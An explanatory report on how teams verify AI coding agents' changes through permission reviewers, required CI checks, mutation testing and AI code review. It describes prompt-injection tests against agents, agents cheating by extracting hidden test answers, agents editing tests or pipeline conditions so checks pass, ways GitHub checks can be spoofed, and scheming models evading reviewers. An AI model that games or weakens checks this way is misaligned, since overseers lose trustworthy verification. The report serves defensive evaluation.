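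Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

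The zero successes are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. Even with Claude Code's permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, since 19.03% succeeded when Codex ran with Full Access, and it made a visible difference. Ten attempts at one scenario are also not independent. If each scenario counts only once, zero successes in 72 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

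A month later, the security researcher Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three of five runs. A variant succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* contrasts these rates with the zero that Anthropic reported. Rehberger warned that the samples were too small to give a general success rate. They do show that someone looking for a weakness in August could find one, which tests on a fixed set of scenarios can't rule out. Willison responded to Anthropic's claims by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

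Auto mode has performed worst when requests are ambiguous in ordinary ways. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for system administration tasks in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent or the risk was not. The resulting sessions contained 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable actions that reached its reviewer.

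Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in its first weeks and deliberately chose unclear requests, so their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Their result does suggest that the prompt for a headless run, such as a nightly job, should specify details like which old branches it means, because nobody will be at the screen to clarify.

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode in October at Singapore Management University in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). Of 682 tasks with a hidden risk, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool destroyed a file, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers ran the official Claude Code program with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, rather than Anthropic's models. The results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's rules and design than about the product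 Anthropic's customers use.

### Commands that hide their effects

The tasks with destructive tools show that a reviewer model, like a person, has trouble judging a command from its text alone. `make clean` normally deletes files that a build left behind, but in one project the same command might delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, turns off outside network access, and executes the command while recording what it does. It then gives a model a short report of the files changed, connections attempted and secrets read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

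Caper reduced the harm on the 102 destructive-tool tasks from 62.7% to 6.9% when it replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer. When it ran as a separate system, the rate was 7.8%. The researchers also paired each dangerous tool with a harmless one that used the same command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tools, while the same model without the report of effects blocked 61.8%. Simply making the reviewer more suspicious would have stopped many dangerous commands, but also most of the safe ones.

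The same researchers designed both Caper and the set of 102 tasks, so somebody else should repeat the comparison. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a message that has left the container. A program could also behave well during the trial and do harm later, and none of the tests included an attacker trying to exploit this.

### Consent, scheming and unreviewed edits

A reviewer with better evidence about an action's effects can still misjudge whether the user wanted them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as overwriting shared history, but mistook something in the conversation for permission. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer took this to cover a force push. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the side effects of every version it tried outweighed the benefit.

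Under the current rules, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. This is hard to arrange for a headless run, where the only approval may be a paragraph somebody wrote months earlier. Prohibitions in the prompt can also fail. If the prompt includes "don't push", the reviewer will block pushes, but Claude Code shortens long conversations and may remove that instruction, whereas a deny rule would still apply.

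Some customers in Vorwerck's article don't let auto mode approve certain actions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks each action himself when a session touches production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. In a headless run, a team can do something similar by denying the agent the tools for such actions.

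Neither company claims that its reviewer would stop a model that deliberately works against its users. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tuned auto mode for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though it notes that blocking a harmful action works whatever the model's motive.

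A well-meaning agent can also do harm through actions that are never reviewed. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would have happened inside its default workspace, without reaching Auto-review. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode approves automatically. When the usual command wasn't available, agents sometimes got the same result by editing the underlying files. On clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

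A sandbox can keep such an edit from reaching the rest of the computer, but most runs are meant to put the edited code into the product. Whether the shop's agent renamed a function correctly, renamed it incorrectly or weakened a test, neither reviewer would examine the edit before it happened. Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes disabling a test that guards security, but an ordinary edit inside the project isn't checked against that list, so the reviewer can respond only later, for instance when the agent commits the change. Claude Code's protected files also don't include the folder where GitHub keeps its instructions for automated tests. The agent's code may therefore go unexamined until the pull request's required checks run, and the agent may have edited some of those checks.

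## Test runs and required checks before a merge

If no person reads a pull request from the shop's agent, whether it merges depends on the results of the automated build and test jobs, and perhaps on an AI reviewer's comments.

### What GitHub counts as a pass

A repository can run dozens of jobs, but only those an administrator has marked as required can block a merge. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a required check must pass on the latest commit, so a pass on one of the agent's earlier commits doesn't count. If GitHub has tested a trial merge with the main branch, the trial merge must pass instead.

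Two pull requests can each pass their tests but fail once both are merged, for example when one renames a function and the other adds a call to it under the old name. To catch this, a team can require every branch to include the latest main code before it merges, or use a merge queue, which tests waiting changes in combination. Both options require more test runs.

GitHub counts a required check as passed if its result is success, neutral or skipped. If a job's conditions for running aren't met, GitHub skips it and reports success. When a job fails, GitHub also skips the jobs that depend on it, and a skipped job might not block the merge. For example, if a team requires only a final "ready to merge" job that runs after the tests, and the tests fail, GitHub skips the final job and the pull request can merge. The team can avoid this by requiring the tests themselves, or by making the final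 job always run and check the other jobs' results.

GitHub's *Status checks* states that anyone with write permission to a repository can set the result of any check. An agent with that permission could record a pass for tests that never ran, unless the team requires the result to come from a specific app.

Auto-merge depends on the same settings. In *AI Agent Governance*, Mikhalev (2026), an engineer who maintains over a hundred public repositories with the help of agents, describes testing the recipe in GitHub's documentation for merging library updates automatically. He set up a private repository with one check that always failed but wasn't required, and the recipe's command merged the pull request in two seconds. Once he made the check required, the same command waited and nothing merged.

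GitHub's documentation advises requiring checks alongside the recipe. But the rule must match a job's name in each repository, so if someone renames the job, all merges in that repository stop until someone updates the rule. Mikhalev instead starts his merge job only after the verification job has finished.

### What each kind of check can find

| Check | What it does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
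|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Assembles the product from its code | Missing files, parts that don't fit together | Code that builds but does the wrong thing |
| Static analysis | Examines the code without running it | Suspicious patterns, such as a value that may be empty | Valid code that nobody wanted |
| Security scan | Looks for known weaknesses and exposed passwords | A library version with a published vulnerability | A new vulnerability, or a customer who can see someone else's orders |
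| Unit tests | Run small parts of the code and compare the results with expected ones | A wrong result for an input somebody chose to test | Other inputs, and faults between parts |
| Integration tests | Run several parts together | Parts that disagree about the format of a date or price | Rare combinations, and conditions that exist only in production |

If the shop's agent had overlooked one use of the renamed function, the build or a unit test would probably have failed. The new rounding rule is harder to catch. The old and new rules are both valid code with no security weakness, so only a test that uses a price with half a cent in it and checks for the right result would reveal the change.

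Even that test would miss the problem if it replaced the pricing library with a mock, a simple stand-in for a real component. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but this one would keep returning €10.13 however the real library rounded. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits.

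### Measuring the strength of a test suite

The simplest measure is coverage. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage also requires the tests to exercise both outcomes of each decision in the code, so a test suite for a discount needs one customer who gets it and one who doesn't. Coverage shows which code the tests never run, but not whether they would fail if the code they do run had a fault. For example, a single test with a price of €10.00 runs the whole rounding function and passes under either rounding rule.

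Mutation testing measures this by planting faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. It then runs the tests on each copy. If a test gives a different result than it gave on the original, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (mutants killed + mutants that survived)

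Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. No test could kill them, so the calculation should leave them out. If a tool makes 50 mutants, 2 of them equivalent to the original, and the tests kill 36, the score is 36 ÷ 48, or 75%. The 12 survivors point to missing tests. The tool has to run the tests on every mutant, so a five-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants would take about 83 hours of computing without shortcuts. Mutation tools normally don't change outside libraries, so the shop's tests could get an excellent score and still miss a change in how its library rounds.

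Judged by mutation score, agents seem to write tests about as well as people do. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests scored 75%, Cursor's 65%, people's 57% and Codex's 55%. Claude's tests were also no weaker than people's in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026), though the paper cautions that such scores predict only weakly how well tests find real faults. Agents did much worse in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where they wrote whole test suites from specifications. They tested the main functions but left out unusual inputs and combinations. One model, Sol, scored 25.5% with a detailed specification but 4.0% with only the developers' own documentation.

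Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied cases where models write both the code and the tests. They collected faulty solutions to small Python tasks from five models and removed the faults that were easy to find. For each task they kept only the hardest remaining fault, which left 6,066 faults. They then built test suites from a large pool of model-written tests, aiming for the highest coverage or mutation score the pool allowed.

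On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, meaning that at least one test made the faulty program give a wrong answer. They detected only about 1% to 2%, because for the rest of the triggered faults, no test that triggered the fault had the right expected answer. A model that sees faulty code while writing tests tends to use the code's actual behavior as the expected behavior. When the researchers hid the code and had the model work out the expected answers from the task description, detection improved but never exceeded about 30%.

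The 1% to 2% figure shows that a test suite can have a high mutation score and still miss nearly all the faults that are hard to detect. It doesn't measure how often tests catch ordinary faults, because Hamidi and colleagues had already discarded 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty solutions because almost any test would reveal them.

### One thousand changes

Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The tests catch 80% of the faulty changes and never block a sound one.

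| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Faulty | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Before the tests, one change in ten was faulty. Of the 920 changes that pass, 20 are still faulty, or about 2.2%, and running the same tests again won't find them.

How reliable a pass is also depends on how many of the proposed changes are faulty. If 300 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the same tests would let through 60 of them among 760 passes, or 7.9%. A team that starts accepting agents' changes with its old tests may therefore merge more faults, even though the tests still catch the same share of them.

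When a check blocks a change, the agent usually reads the error, edits the code and tries again. Suppose it properly repairs 60 of the 80 blocked changes and gets the other 20 to pass while they are still wrong. All 1,000 changes then pass, and 40 of them are faulty, twice as many as if the team had discarded the blocked ones.

### Patches that passed but maintainers would reject

Another way to judge a patch is to have the project's maintainers, who decide what code goes in, review it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers review 296 agent-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified. This widely used benchmark gives agents real issues from Python projects and scores their fixes with tests the agents can't see. The maintainers worked on three of those projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

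The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency and found that maintainers would still reject about half of the agent patches that passed the tests. An earlier METR comparison used only 18 tasks and one model, with METR staff as reviewers.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejection rate of half isn't the rate at which faults escape testing. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise. The most recent model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so newer agents may do better. Still, a project that merged every patch that passed the tests would have accepted a lot of code that its maintainers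 didn't want.

### When the tests are wrong

The 1,000-change example assumed that the tests never block correct changes. OpenAI has twice checked whether this holds for benchmark tests, most of which came from real pull requests.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one implementation. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

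OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing, so its 59.4% figure overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 flawed tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4%, and software engineers flagged 34.1%. The engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The pipeline put that figure at 4.1%.

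The best models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. OpenAI has an interest in how people read the scores because its models compete on these benchmarks, but its examples are public, so anyone can check them.

Required checks can block correct code because programmers write many tests to confirm their own solution, and these tests can fail when an agent solves the same problem differently. A person would recognise that the test is wrong and change it. An agent may do the same, but an agent whose code is wrong can also pass the check by changing the test.

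### Passing the test without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass tests by exploiting the scoring system. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as any attempt to exploit faults in the test environment or use a forbidden strategy. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had run on its standard agent program. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

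METR's estimate depended on what it did with those attempts.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. If it had trusted its automatic scores, though, it would have credited the model with tasks more than twenty times as long as under its usual method. METR's summary doesn't give the cheating rate, and METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often cheating occurs. We therefore can't predict from this result how often Sol would cheat in a company's repository. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks in its documentation for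 the model, as quoted by R&D World.

Other models have taken shortcuts too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites experiments by Zhong and colleagues in which the tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. The agents often edited or bypassed the tests.

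Agents don't game the tests on every task. In Sion and April's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. Agents may be more likely to game the tests when the honest solution is very hard or impossible, as it was in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

### Agents that edit their own checks

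Suppose the shop did have a test that expected €10.125 to become €10.13. After the library update, the test fails. The agent reads in the release notes that the new rule gives €10.12, updates the expected price, and the check passes. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, since tests often need updating when code changes. But the test was the shop's only record of the rounding rule the accounts department wanted, and the agent has overwritten it.

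Verification becomes circular when the same change alters both the product and the check meant to test it. This can happen in the pipeline files, which contain the instructions for running the checks. GitHub keeps these files in the repository, so a pull request can edit them. If an agent gives a required job a condition that is never true, GitHub will skip the job and report success.

Little evidence suggests that agents usually pass checks by removing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. Those with agent involvement added tests more often than the others and were less likely to modify or delete existing ones. But counts like these can't show why someone changed a test, and a single weakened test can let a fault through.

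In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) measured how often anyone visibly intervened in changes to pipelines and other infrastructure. They studied 26,999 pull requests from two datasets, all in projects with more than 100 stars. The pull requests were opened in June and July 2025 and merged by the end of August. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the product's code and its infrastructure, and most of these changed the files that control automated tests and releases.

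Larger changes might attract more review for reasons unrelated to infrastructure, so the researchers paired each of these pull requests with one that changed only product code and had a similar number of product files. The pairs also matched on the agent, the part of the project, the type of programming language and whether the change touched tests. The researchers then counted the pull requests that merged without a review or comment from anyone except the author.

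| Author and dataset | Matched pairs | Merged without inspection: code and infrastructure | Merged without inspection: code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 19.0% | 21.5% |

Results differ between the datasets on whether people look more or less closely at an agent's change when it touches infrastructure. The increase in MOSAIC-3M comes from only 80 pairs and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In both datasets, though, agents' infrastructure changes merged without visible inspection more than twice as often as people's did in MOSAIC-3M. These agent changes typically merged within about half an hour.

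One explanation is that project owners use agents on their own repositories and merge the results themselves. To test it, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 pull requests of all kinds from outside contributors, who had no permission to merge anything. People's pull requests got a review in 82.7% of cases and agents' in 63.6%. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for the agents. (Odds are the chance of review divided by the chance of no review, so they fall more steeply than the percentages.)

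Somebody with permission must still have merged those changes or set up a program to do it, and may have read them without commenting. Duma and colleagues found almost no difference in human review between agents' and people's changes in the same repositories, so some of the gap may come from differences between projects. The study also covers only merged changes and agents from mid-2025. It shows that many infrastructure changes had no visible reviewer, but doesn't measure how many of them weakened a check.

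### Defences and their costs

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring approval from someone other than the author whenever a pull request touches pipeline or infrastructure files, and turning off auto-merge for those changes. On GitHub, a team can do this by naming owners for particular folders. In the study, 9% to 10% of agents' pull requests touched infrastructure, so about nine in ten could still merge without a person, while the rest would have to wait for approval. When people reviewed or commented on agents' combined code and infrastructure changes, the median time to merge was 16 hours in one dataset and 50 in the other, though people may have commented more on the harder changes.

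Assigning an owner to the test files as well would require human approval more often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that 23% of agents' commits add or modify tests. Letting agents add tests freely and requiring approval only when they change or delete existing ones would reduce the number of approvals.

A team can also keep some checks where the agent can't edit them, such as in a separate repository. This prevents the agent from weakening a test to make it pass, but also from making legitimate updates. When the shop's library renames a function, any protected test that uses the old name will fail until someone else corrects it.

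Hidden tests are a stronger check because an agent can't tailor its code to tests it has never seen. Sion and April had a fresh session of the same model write hidden tests from the specification, then strengthen them after reading the program. The agent that built the program saw only the failing inputs and an explanation of what went wrong. To compare the hidden tests with the builder's own, the researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the three services. The builder's tests caught 85.1% and the hidden tests caught 95.4%.

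The independent tests did better because the builder sometimes implemented a subtle rule correctly but didn't test it. Tests written by a model from another company caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. The researchers tried only one such model, so this result may reflect that model's ability rather than the value of using a different company's model.

The extra tests used about 126,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run and rejected a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Fixing a bug in the researchers' test runner reduced that to 8 runs. Fewer than 1% of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a merge. In a run without a human approver, someone would have to review the rejections afterward, or the agent would have to be allowed to overrule the tests.

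All these checks also create a risk because they run the agent's code. A pipeline job may have access to passwords or permission to publish the product, and code in the pull request could misuse them. GitHub therefore treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor by default, and a person has to click "Approve and run workflows" before any jobs start. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* describes a setting, added in March 2026, that lets administrators remove this step. The agent can then find out whether its tests pass without waiting for a person to approve the run.

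The risk of this setting depends on what the jobs can access. If the shop's test job has no passwords and can't publish anything, skipping the approval adds little risk. But if the job has the key for releasing the shop's software, a malicious setup script in a library update could use that key before any test fails.

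## Review of the change by a second model

Required checks compare code with expectations someone has already written down. An AI reviewer, a model that reads a pull request and comments on it, can also look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. In the shop example, the AI reviewer read the library update and raised no objection. How much reassurance that provides depends on what the reviewer was given and how often similar reviewers miss real faults.

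### How a reviewer reaches a finding

The simplest AI reviewer is a model given only the changed lines and an instruction to find bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried this early on, and its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the results as a flood of vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. A model that sees only the changed lines has to guess what the rest of the function contains.

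Newer reviewers can search the whole repository. Guidini, Dubey and Shin describe one from Sentry, a company that makes error-tracking software, in *Building a Code Review system that uses prod data to predict bugs*. Its agents get the changed code, the pull request's description and the commit messages, and can search the repository, the web, and records of errors the product has had in use. If a pull request changes more than five files, a model first picks out the files most likely to contain errors. A drafting agent then lists at most three suspected bugs, for instance that a value will be empty when a customer has no address. A separate agent investigates each one, and a final agent writes comments on those the investigation supports.

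Cloudflare instead runs up to seven reviewers with different specialties, such as security and performance. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings and judges how serious each one is. Anthropic has several agents look for bugs in parallel, then has other agents vote on each finding. OpenAI's reviewer can run code to check whether a possible bug is real. At the shop, it could run the old and new rounding functions on €10.125 and find the difference in seconds, but only if it had already identified the rounding as a possible problem.

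The review usually produces comments attached to particular lines and labelled by severity. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, these comments neither approve nor block a pull request. Cloudflare's reviewer can do both, and other companies have written rules under which a model's verdict counts as an approval.

### OpenAI's reviewer comments sparingly

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds, so a recall of 70% means a false-negative rate of 30%. A reviewer that reports every possible fault has higher recall but lower precision.

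Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained OpenAI's reviewer and why they gave up some recall for precision. Developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and then it catches nothing. The researchers therefore want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

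Suppose catching a real fault saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes on average. A comment with a 20% chance loses 6 minutes (12 − 10 − 8 = −6), so the reviewer shouldn't post it. The break-even point is about 29%.

That calculation is based on a person reading the comments. If another agent checks them overnight, checking may take much less effort, and it could make sense to post weaker suspicions too. Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms from the automated checks they use in training, where catching mistakes matters most. The standard reviewer is designed around how many false alarms a person will tolerate, but a team using it in an unattended pipeline can adjust this with written instructions in the repository.

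In one study, people evaluated reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects to find out whether repository access improves them. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

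OpenAI also tracked how often the reviewer's comments led to code changes. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Across OpenAI's own engineering work, 52.7% of comments led to a change.

About half the comments led to no code change. Some were probably wrong, while others may have been right but too minor to act on. A code change doesn't prove that a comment was right either, since authors often had Codex make the change. These figures also don't measure recall, because they wouldn't include a fault in one of the 64% of Codex pull requests that received no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

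### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic launched its own reviewer, Code Review for Claude Code, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* explains that the company did so because its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and many pull requests were being skimmed instead of read carefully.

ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that 16% of Anthropic's pull requests got substantive comments before the company introduced the reviewer, and 54% did afterward. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Reviews took about 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25 each, so a company that merges 1,000 pull requests a month would pay $15,000 to $25,000 a month.

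Anthropic also reported that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is a good estimate of the error rate only if engineers checked every finding and marked every wrong one. An engineer who ignores a wrong finding, or tells Claude to deal with it, may not mark it as incorrect.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made Claude Code's responses worse for some users that spring, and the company had resolved all three by 20 April. Anthropic had announced in March that its reviewer ran on nearly every pull request. A miss rate can't be calculated from three failures, but they show that problems big enough for users to notice could reach them while this reviewer was in use.

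### Twenty-one known bugs

Measuring recall requires a set of known faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes such a test, also run by Anthropic. It used 21 logic bugs (cases where software breaks a rule it should follow) from four open-source projects, including the SQLite database.

Claude Mythos 5, working as a code-reviewing agent, received the source code from before each of 21 bugs was fixed. A bug counted as found only if the model submitted an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. It found 11 of the 21 bugs, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

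Reviewing the shop's code is much easier for a model that has been told half a cent must round up than for one that has to infer this from the code. A team can write such rules in a file called `REVIEW.md`, which Anthropic's reviewer reads. The file won't help quite as much as the hint did in the experiment, because the researchers supplied the one rule that mattered, while a real file might contain fifty irrelevant ones. Someone also has to realise that the rounding rule should be included.

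Newer models did much better without the hint, though this may be partly because they remembered some of the bugs. When Anthropic asked the models about the 21 bugs without showing them the code, nine were unfamiliar to every model.

| Model | Found, of all 21 bugs | Found, of the 9 unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

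The test favored the model by allowing three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 submitted inputs in each, and requiring only one success. But the model had to search a whole program, while a pull request shows a reviewer where to look. Mythos 5 succeeded on 11 of the 21 bugs, and with so few bugs, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 30% to 74%. The tests also turned up 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects, 127 of which Anthropic was reporting to the maintainers as new. Those findings were checked by a model rather than a person, but if even half of the 127 are real, the tests uncovered many bugs that people had missed.

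### Shared blind spots

OpenAI's reviewer and the Codex agent whose work it reviews are the same underlying model with different tasks. If the model can't identify a library call as unsafe, it may use the call when writing code and then approve it when reviewing.

Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of this. They collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex found with different amounts of reasoning. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it reasoned less. The researchers still conclude that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened, because authors act on the reviewer's comments about as often for both kinds of code.

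The lower recall could mean that the model overlooks its own kind of mistake, or that Codex's remaining bugs are harder because Codex has already fixed the easy ones. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't detect the worst case, a blind spot that every version of the model shares, because it includes only bugs that an OpenAI reviewer had already found.

Models from different companies may share weaknesses too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses 600 programming tasks chosen because earlier models tended to make the same type of mistake on them. A Claude model that had played no part in choosing the tasks made the expected type of mistake on 62.8% of them. Some tasks may lead anyone, human or model, to make a certain mistake. Human-written solutions contained a vulnerability 22.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Claude. The study measures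 how models write code, and a model may recognise a mistake when reviewing code that it would make when writing it.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) argues that reviewers should come from different companies. He notes that every reviewer and voter in Anthropic's process is Claude, so if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it. His own set-up adds a second review by Codex, Grok or Gemini. Over five weeks, he found 51 second reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of them reported at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug caused the software to count a refund twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second reviewers' findings were wrong.

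These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some commits arrived between the two reviews, so Claude had no chance to catch the bugs in them. More importantly, he didn't run a second Claude review for comparison. Any second review might have found some of the 44, particularly since Claude's first reviews ran at medium effort.

Sion and April's experiment with hidden tests included a similar comparison. A fresh session of the same model improved on the builder's own tests, and the one model from another company didn't. But the models were writing tests, which is a different task from reviewing a pull request.

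On Anthropic's Claude Code team, a second agent with a fresh context reviews the changed lines before anyone opens a pull request (Wang et al., 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). The second agent can't inherit the first one's belief that the code is finished, but it still has all of the model's gaps in knowledge. The largest measured improvement came from a different instruction, the hint that raised Mythos 5's score from 11 bugs to 20. A team that can add only one extra step should probably start by writing down its rules.

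### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents can already replace mandatory human review for most changes. He draws on existing studies and presents no new data.

He first claims that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost. His evidence that they can find defects comes partly from SWE-bench, where agents' success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench measures how well agents write fixes, and OpenAI no longer considers the benchmark's best-known version a good measure even of that. His better argument is that the human standard is low, since only about one in seven review comments at Microsoft concerned a defect. A model that finds half of a set of subtle bugs without a hint could well be a better reviewer than a tired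 colleague, though Anthropic didn't test people on the same 21 bugs.

The claim is weakest for the social purposes of review. Monperrus argues that agents can write explanations on demand, and that these are more useful than a busy colleague's passing remarks. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* ("Still Worn Out by PRs?"), a Japanese summary of Wang's article, reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of Claude Code and that people ask Claude for an explanation when they need one.

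However, a developer has to know there is something to ask about. Willison quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher, who argues that having to read another team's code and ask them about it was partly a waste of time, but also showed both sides whether they still agreed. "This friction synchronizes people," Ronacher writes. DX's *What are code reviews even for* reports that the team behind Meta's automated review system also expects that knowledge transfer could suffer. Monperrus names team awareness as one of the purposes agents can serve, but his list of arguments omits it and covers security instead.

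He claims that having people review agents' code is a dead end, because it provides no real assurance and can't keep up. The claim that it can't keep up has good support. *Code review bottlenecks*, by the customer-support software company Assembled, reports that the company's median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. He and colleagues found that overloaded reviewers approved most of the additional pull requests without comment.

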